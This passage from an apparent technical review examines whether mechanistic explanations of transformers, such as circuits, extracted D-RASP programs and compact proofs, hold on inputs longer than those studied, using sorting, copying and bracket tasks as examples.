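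One way to find a circuit is to score connections separately at each token position. The circuit might then include a connection from token 3 to token 12 through a certain head. Averaging these scores across prompts makes sense only if token 3 plays the same role in every prompt, so all prompts need the same layout and number of tokens. The finished circuit doesn't cover positions beyond that length.

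The other way is to add up each connection's scores over all positions. This gives a circuit that can run at any length, but it no longer specifies which tokens a head has to read. Adding can also hide important connections, because a score of +100 at one position cancels a score of −100 at another. On the name task in GPT-2 Small, the top 1% of connections changed by 17% depending on whether scores could cancel, compared with 4% when only the sample of prompts changed.

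Haklay and colleagues offer a partial solution by labeling stretches of text according to their role. For example, "War" and "Black Plague" can both be labeled as the subject of a sentence, although one is longer. This helps when the parts of an input get longer, but not when there are more of them. If a list to sort grows from 16 items to 17, the labels for the first 16 don't cover the new one.

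A rule such as "attend to the next larger number" is therefore an interpretation that a researcher adds to the circuit.

A circuit can fail when the inputs change in ways much smaller than a new length. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, made variants of four tasks, found a circuit for each variant and tested it on related variants of the same task. Across three models, the circuits transferred in both directions for 43 of 136 pairs of variants, in only one direction for 86 and in neither for 7. They transferred both ways for all nine pairs from a pattern-completion task.

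The example closest to a length test uses prompts that list which object is in which box and then ask about one box. In a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the circuit for the first object in the list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on questions about that object and 0.27 on questions about the eighth. Circuits transferred less well between positions that were farther apart.

Finding one circuit from varied prompts doesn't solve the problem. Rai and colleagues mixed equal numbers of addition and box prompts and found a circuit with a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes, although the circuit for either task alone failed on the other. Most of the combined circuit's connections came from the two separate circuits, so the method had merged two mechanisms into one circuit. It could presumably also merge separate solutions for different lengths, which Ebrahimi and colleagues' sharing factor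 suggests transformers tend to learn.

In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) take the most pessimistic view, arguing that a circuit for a whole task may be unattainable because a task has an unlimited number of possible sentence templates. In GPT-2 Small, templates for subject–verb agreement fell into two groups whose circuits shared almost no connections. In one case, they used a circuit from one sentence to push the model toward plural verbs in another, but the model favored singular verbs instead.

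### Are these failures of the tools?

Defenders of mechanistic explanation can reply that these are faults in particular tools and checks, and that two circuits can look different but do the same thing. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) provides good evidence for the second point. The researchers extracted 75 circuits from five models, all for copying a repeated sequence, and varied only how common the tokens were. The circuits had different connections, but those found using rare tokens also worked on common ones, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the circuits was enough for at least 99% of their performance. The same tests were able to detect a difference in small models that the researchers had trained to use two separate mechanisms.

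This weakens the argument of Wu and colleagues, which rests largely on how little the circuits overlap. Rewording a prompt also does not always change the circuit much. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared circuits for rating prompts before and after rewording the instructions, and found that they differed about as much as circuits from two halves of the same data. The results of Rai and colleagues are harder to dismiss, because they ran each circuit on the other variant and measured what it did.

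Researchers proposed or tested repairs for many of the failures. Friedman and colleagues expect that fitting their simplifications to more varied strings would close some of the gaps, though the simplifications may still lose a feature that matters only on rare inputs because it is too weak. Zhang and colleagues recovered most of the missing errors by adding heads. Rai and colleagues grouped prompts by the connections they relied on before looking for circuits. This largely separated the two variants in the seven pairs where neither circuit had transferred, but in the other pairs it was not consistently better than grouping at random.

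The reply refutes the claim that explanations can never extend to new inputs. It doesn't justify the inference from short inputs to all lengths, because these repairs require examples of the inputs on which the first explanation failed. Zhang and colleagues needed prompts that the model got wrong, and grouping works only if the data already contain every kind of prompt. No such examples exist for untested lengths. The defender needs an explanation that includes the quantities that change with length. For a sorting model, these would include each head's score margin and how it shrinks as the numbers get closer together. Such an explanation would predict the length at which the model starts to fail, and a test on longer lists could prove it wrong.

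## Explanations that held on new inputs

A circuit is a list of connections, usually for inputs of one layout, whereas a program consists of instructions that apply to every token. A program therefore predicts how the model will behave on inputs of any length, and a test on longer inputs can prove it wrong. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues developed an automatic way to extract such programs from small trained transformers. Their results are the best evidence that some of these models run a short, general algorithm.

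### Rewriting a transformer as a program

The extracted programs are in D-RASP, a relative of C-RASP that computes averages with softmax, as a transformer does. Each position starts with two variables, its token and its position number. Four kinds of instruction then build new variables:

| Instruction | What it does | Matching part of the transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Select | Scores earlier positions by comparing their variables with the current one's | Queries and keys |
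| Aggregate | Turns the scores into weights and averages a variable | The rest of the attention head |
| Element-wise operation | Transforms the variables at a single position | MLP |
| Project | Turns a variable into scores for the possible outputs | Output layer |

The translation works because the residual stream is a sum. At the input, each position's vector is a token part plus a position part. An attention score multiplies one position's vector by another's, so it splits exactly into four terms: token with token, token with position, position with token, and position with position. Each term becomes a "select". The head's output also splits into an average of tokens and an average of positions. Repeating this for every layer gives a separate variable for each path information can take through the network.

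The number of paths grows very quickly with depth. With four heads per layer, and with each MLP split into separate functions of its inputs, every layer multiplies the number of variables by ten, so four layers increase it from 2 to 20,000. The number of "select" instructions grows with the square of the number of variables. A one-layer model becomes a 56-line program, and a four-layer model becomes a program of 16,201,616 lines.

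Only layer normalization prevents an exact translation, because its divisor differs from vector to vector and the result no longer splits into separate parts. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues replace the divisor with a constant, and the method works only if this barely affects the model's predictions.

### Pruning to a few lines

To shorten the program, the researchers put an adjustable gate on every connection. A closed gate replaces the connection's signal with a learned constant. They train all the gates together to keep the output probabilities close to the original model's while leaving as few connections open as possible. Each constant is the same at every position, which keeps the program from depending on a particular layout. Pruning begins with whole heads and MLPs and splits only those that remain into finer paths, which avoids writing out the 16-million-line version.

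The researchers next replaced learned matrices with simple rules, such as "select positions that hold the same token", wherever the program still matched the model afterward. This worked for about a third of the "select" instructions and a fifth of the MLP operations. They interpreted the rest by inspecting the inputs and outputs.

A program's match accuracy is the share of inputs on which it matches every one of the model's predictions, so a single different token in a long output makes the whole input a mismatch. The researchers keep the shortest program that reaches 90%. For finding the most frequent letter, the one-layer and four-layer models yielded equivalent three-line programs. These programs average all the tokens to get each letter's share of the string, then output the letter with the largest share.

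### Two extracted programs

The program for copying a string without repeated tokens is easy to follow. Suppose the string is 14, 23, 6, 9 and the model has just written 23:

1. Every position selects the position before it and stores that position's token. The position of 6 in the input therefore holds a record of 23.
2. The current position selects the one whose record matches the latest token, 23.
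3. It retrieves the token there, which is 6, and outputs it.

Special rules handle the first token, and a constant bias toward the end marker stops the copying when no other token scores higher. This is the induction circuit, which theorists had already proposed for the task, but the extraction method did not start from their proposal. Every operation in the program is one of the simple rules, so a reader can verify that the program copies any string with no repeated tokens.

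The program for brackets up to depth 4 is even shorter. The model reads opening brackets (a) and closing brackets (b), and after each one it lists the symbols that may come next:

1. A head averages all the tokens equally, which gives the shares of a's, b's and the start marker.
2. An element-wise operation compares the shares. It allows another a if #a − #b is less than 4 times the number of start markers, a b if #a is greater than #b, and the end of the string if the two are equal.
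3. The results go straight to the output.

There is only one start marker, so its share is 1/n after n tokens, and the program can use it to convert shares back into counts. After the start marker and "aaab", the shares of a, b and the marker are 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5. The share of a minus the share of b is 2/5, which is less than 4/5, so another a is allowed. These are essentially the comparisons in the C-RASP program for the same language.

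The copying program consists entirely of simple rules, but the comparison step here is a learned function, which the researchers describe from its output on eleven sample inputs. One extra bracket changes the shares by about 1/n, so the function has to respond to smaller differences as the string grows, and it may fail on long strings even though the rule it implements is correct at every length. The model scored 100% up to length 100 and 98.3% at lengths 101 to 150. An inability to distinguish such small differences would explain the decline, but the study did not trace the errors.

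### Where extraction worked

The models were trained on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested on inputs of up to 150. On eight of the eleven algorithmic tasks, at least one model generalized to the longer inputs, and extraction succeeded on all eight. Extraction failed on the other three tasks: parity, addition and copying with repeated tokens. Models generalized on 14 of 17 formal languages. Extraction succeeded on 9 of those 14 and on none of the other three.

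In the five exceptions, the constant could not replace layer normalization. One of them is a version of the flip-flop task, in which the last symbol other than 2 must be 0. No C-RASP program exists for it, yet the model scored 100% at lengths 101 to 150. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues suggest that their random test strings were too easy to expose the model's errors. If so, the failed extraction was a better warning of those errors than the length test. But extraction also failed on brackets up to depth 3, where a C-RASP program exists and the model scored perfectly, so a failed extraction is weak evidence by itself.

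They also trained ten models per task, changing only the random seed. The table shows most of the results:

| Task | Models that generalized | Programs extracted | Different programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Sorting | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| Copying, no repeated tokens | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Copying backwards, no repeated tokens | 8 | 9 | 4 |
| Copying, no repeated pairs | 10 | 7 | 4 |
| Counting from one number to another | 1 | 1 | 1 |
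| Three interleaved majority tasks | 0 | 2 | 2 |

At least three models in this table (two on interleaved majority and at least one on backwards copying) yielded a program even though they failed on longer inputs. So a short program that matches a model may describe a procedure that doesn't generalize.

### Did the programs predict anything?

The researchers pruned each program on inputs of up to 150 tokens and then checked it on new inputs from the same range. The models had to generalize from 50 tokens to 150, but the match accuracies don't measure whether the programs generalize to inputs longer than those used for pruning. A program can also meet the 90% threshold if test lengths are spread evenly from 1 to 150 tokens and it matches perfectly up to 135 but fails on everything longer.

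One of their side experiments comes closer to testing whether explanations that fit short inputs also hold on long ones. They took six models that were almost perfect up to length 50 but bad at lengths 101 to 150, and repeated the pruning on the short inputs only. This let them extract programs from three of the models. The programs matched the models on short inputs but not on longer ones, where layer normalization began to matter. For the other three models, extraction failed even within the training lengths.

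A program that accurately describes a model on short inputs can be wrong about longer ones, at least when the model itself fails there. To test whether such programs can predict behavior on longer inputs, researchers would extract them from successful models using lengths up to 50 and check whether they still match the models at 150.

### Sorting by the same steps with different results

The extracted sorting program has one attention step and one sharpening step. The attention head gives the highest scores to numbers slightly larger than the one just written, and lower scores to numbers further above it. The sharpening step, an element-wise operation, then keeps only the number with the most weight. When no larger number is left, the attention spreads out, and the sharpening step turns this pattern into the end marker.

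This is almost the same description as that of Gatmiry and colleagues' single-stage models, which also blend several candidates and then pick one. Those models failed on longer lists, while all ten sorting models of Huang, Bakalova and colleagues succeeded. The set-ups differed in several ways:

| | Models that succeeded | Models that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Attention layers | 1 | 2, with the second unnecessary |
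| Position code | Learned absolute, with random starting points | None |
| Training lists | Up to 50 of 150 possible numbers | 16 of 256 possible numbers |
| Longest test list | 150 numbers, 3 times the training length | 256 numbers, 16 times the training length |

An easier test can't fully explain why some models succeeded where others failed. A list of 150 different numbers from a range of 150 contains only consecutive numbers, which the failed models could not sort even in short lists. The successful models also used absolute positional encodings, although Gatmiry and colleagues say that leaving out positional encodings is necessary. More crowded training lists are still the most likely cause of the success, though neither study isolates their effect.

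"Attend to slightly larger numbers, then sharpen" is true of the model on both sparse and crowded lists, but it leaves out how steeply the scores fall and how small a difference the sharpening step can detect, which determine whether the model can sort a crowded list. Suppose that a head's score falls by 0.3 for each unit above the current number. If the remaining numbers are 15 apart, the next one gets 0.99 of the weight. If they are consecutive, the next one gets only 0.26 and the one after it gets 0.19, so the sharpening step has to distinguish between the two.

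### Predicting wrong answers from the inside

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, used internal mechanisms to predict when Llama 3 8B would answer wrongly. One of their tasks is indirect object identification, where part of the known mechanism is a variable that records whether the first or second name is correct.

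They check the model's answer to a new sentence by copying this variable from it into a sentence with different names that the model completes correctly. If the model used its usual mechanism on the new sentence, it should now choose the name in the copied position. They repeat this with several sentences, and frequent failures suggest the original answer was wrong.

The tests covered five tasks and ten kinds of change, including typos, other languages and distracting text. Each method's score is the chance that it ranks a random correct answer above a random wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5. Copying the variable scored best on eight of the ten changes. On name sentences in another language, it scored 0.997, compared with 0.767 for the best measure of the model's confidence.

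The experiment provides little evidence about length, because only one of the ten changes specifically increased length, and it lowered the model's accuracy only from 97% to 96%. The method also requires running the model on the input in question. It could flag a doubtful answer on a 10,000-token input, but it couldn't predict beforehand that answers to inputs of that length would be unreliable.

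### Predicting which rule a model learned

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues predicted which of their bracket models would follow the nesting rule on new strings, based on how the models' attention behaved on familiar ones. Their simplest predictor checks for an attention head that reliably separates violations of the rule from other positions. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head mostly followed the rule. The predictor missed about a third of the models that mostly followed it.

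A second predictor learned from simple attention statistics, such as the share of weight on the last tenth of the string, and made no use of the nesting rule. The researchers compared both with a predictor that knew only the model's depth, width and weight decay. They tested the three on held-out models, first with a random split and then with one combination of depth and weight decay left out entirely. The scores have the same meaning as before:

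| Predictor | Random split | New combination of settings |
|---|---|---|
| Head that tracks violations | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Depth, width and weight decay | 0.95 | 0.54 |

If similar models have already been tested on new strings, examining a model's internals adds little to what its training settings predict. For a new combination of settings, the internal signals predict much better than the settings do, though a score of 0.73 is far from reliable. The forecast covered only whether a model would follow a rule that the researchers had already written down, so a model that followed an unexpected third rule would count as not following the nesting rule.

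### Building an input that fools the model

Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, breaks lines in fixed-width text, and used the mechanism they found to construct cases where the model fails. The model receives tokens, not individual characters, so it has to add up the tokens' lengths. Its internal vectors for the running character count lie along a curve. Attention heads transform this curve to estimate how much room is left on the line, and the model uses the estimate to decide whether to break.

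The researchers used this account to find character sequences that disrupt the count, which they call "visual illusions". A wrong account would have been unlikely to lead them to such inputs, so the result supports this account of how the model counts. It doesn't show how long a line can be before the account stops applying.

*Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) fitted a helix to a language model's internal vectors for character counts. The helix explained 69% of the variation for counts from 20 to 150, but only 18% for counts from 20 to 300. Training the model to follow the helix more closely raised these figures to 93% and 34%. The helix is therefore a reasonable description of how the model represents counts up to 150, but a poor one for counts up to 300.

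### Proofs built on explanations

The strongest use of an explanation is to prove something with it. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross and colleagues studied one-layer transformers, with attention but no MLPs, that output the largest number in a list of K numbers. They wrote verifiers, programs that take a model's weights and return an accuracy the model is guaranteed to reach. One verifier could run the model on every possible list. With 64 possible numbers, this is feasible for lists of four, of which there are about 17 million, but not for lists of 16, of which there are about 8 × 10²⁸.

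An explanation can shorten the proof because it lets the verifier handle many lists together. For example, if the head always gives larger numbers higher scores, the verifier can focus on the lists where the two largest numbers are hardest to separate. Gross and colleagues found that a better understanding of the model gave shorter proofs, and that more faithful explanations gave tighter bounds. A mistaken explanation can produce a weak guarantee but not a false one, because the verifier checks everything against the actual weights.

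The main obstacle to proving a guarantee close to a model's real accuracy is what Gross and colleagues call compounding structureless errors. An explanation leaves some of the numbers in the weights unexplained, as if they were noise. A proof has to assume the worst case for each piece of noise, and these worst cases add up until the guaranteed accuracy is far below the real one. Gross and colleagues suggest settling for estimates of typical performance instead of strict guarantees, and they leave MLPs, layer normalization and larger models to future work.

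*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) cites later work by Wu and colleagues (2024) and Jaburi and colleagues (2025) that uses the same method. It recommends using the method to evaluate explanations from any source, with the bound measuring accuracy and the length of the proof measuring simplicity.

Unlike the theorems on length complexity, each of these proofs covers only lists of a fixed size K, so none of them shows whether a model will generalize to longer inputs. A guarantee for lists of four numbers, for example, does not apply to lists of five.

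### Stating how far an explanation reaches

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that claims about a model's internals should be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. Researchers who claim that a model runs an algorithm should therefore specify the inputs on which they expect the claim to hold, and several checks can help identify them.

The first is to measure the score margins of the attention heads that do the lookups, at several lengths and on both typical inputs and the hardest ones. If the right token always outscores every other token by at least m, it keeps more than half of the attention weight up to about exp(m) tokens, or about 1,480 tokens when m is 7.3. Where the margin shrinks with length, as in sorting, measurements at a few lengths would show how fast.

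Researchers can also test inputs that are rare at short lengths but common at long ones, often without making the input longer. Sixteen consecutive numbers are enough to distinguish the two kinds of sorting model. For the flip-flop task, researchers can use a string in which the last "write" is far back. To find such inputs, they need some idea of what changes with length, which a good mechanistic explanation should provide.

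An explanation of one trained model may not apply to another with the same training score. Only one of the ten counting models generalized, so examining just that one would have given a misleading picture of the rest. Extracting a program from every seed is slow, but Sun and Toneva (2026) compare models without first explaining them in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*. They alter parts of each model that don't affect its answers, then check whether the model's internal vectors resemble those of its own altered copies more than those of the other model. In a test on 600 models built to run six known algorithms, this method separated the sorting algorithms from the counting ones. Every input had ten numbers, so the test may miss differences that appear only at other lengths.

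Finally, the explanation should state a maximum length and a number format. The bracket program shows why both matter. When a string has one more a than b, the two shares are 1/2 and 1/2 − 1/n. Neighboring bfloat16 numbers just below one half are 1/512 apart. If the model stores the two shares separately in that format, they round to the same number from about 1,000 tokens on, and the program may end a string while a bracket is still open.
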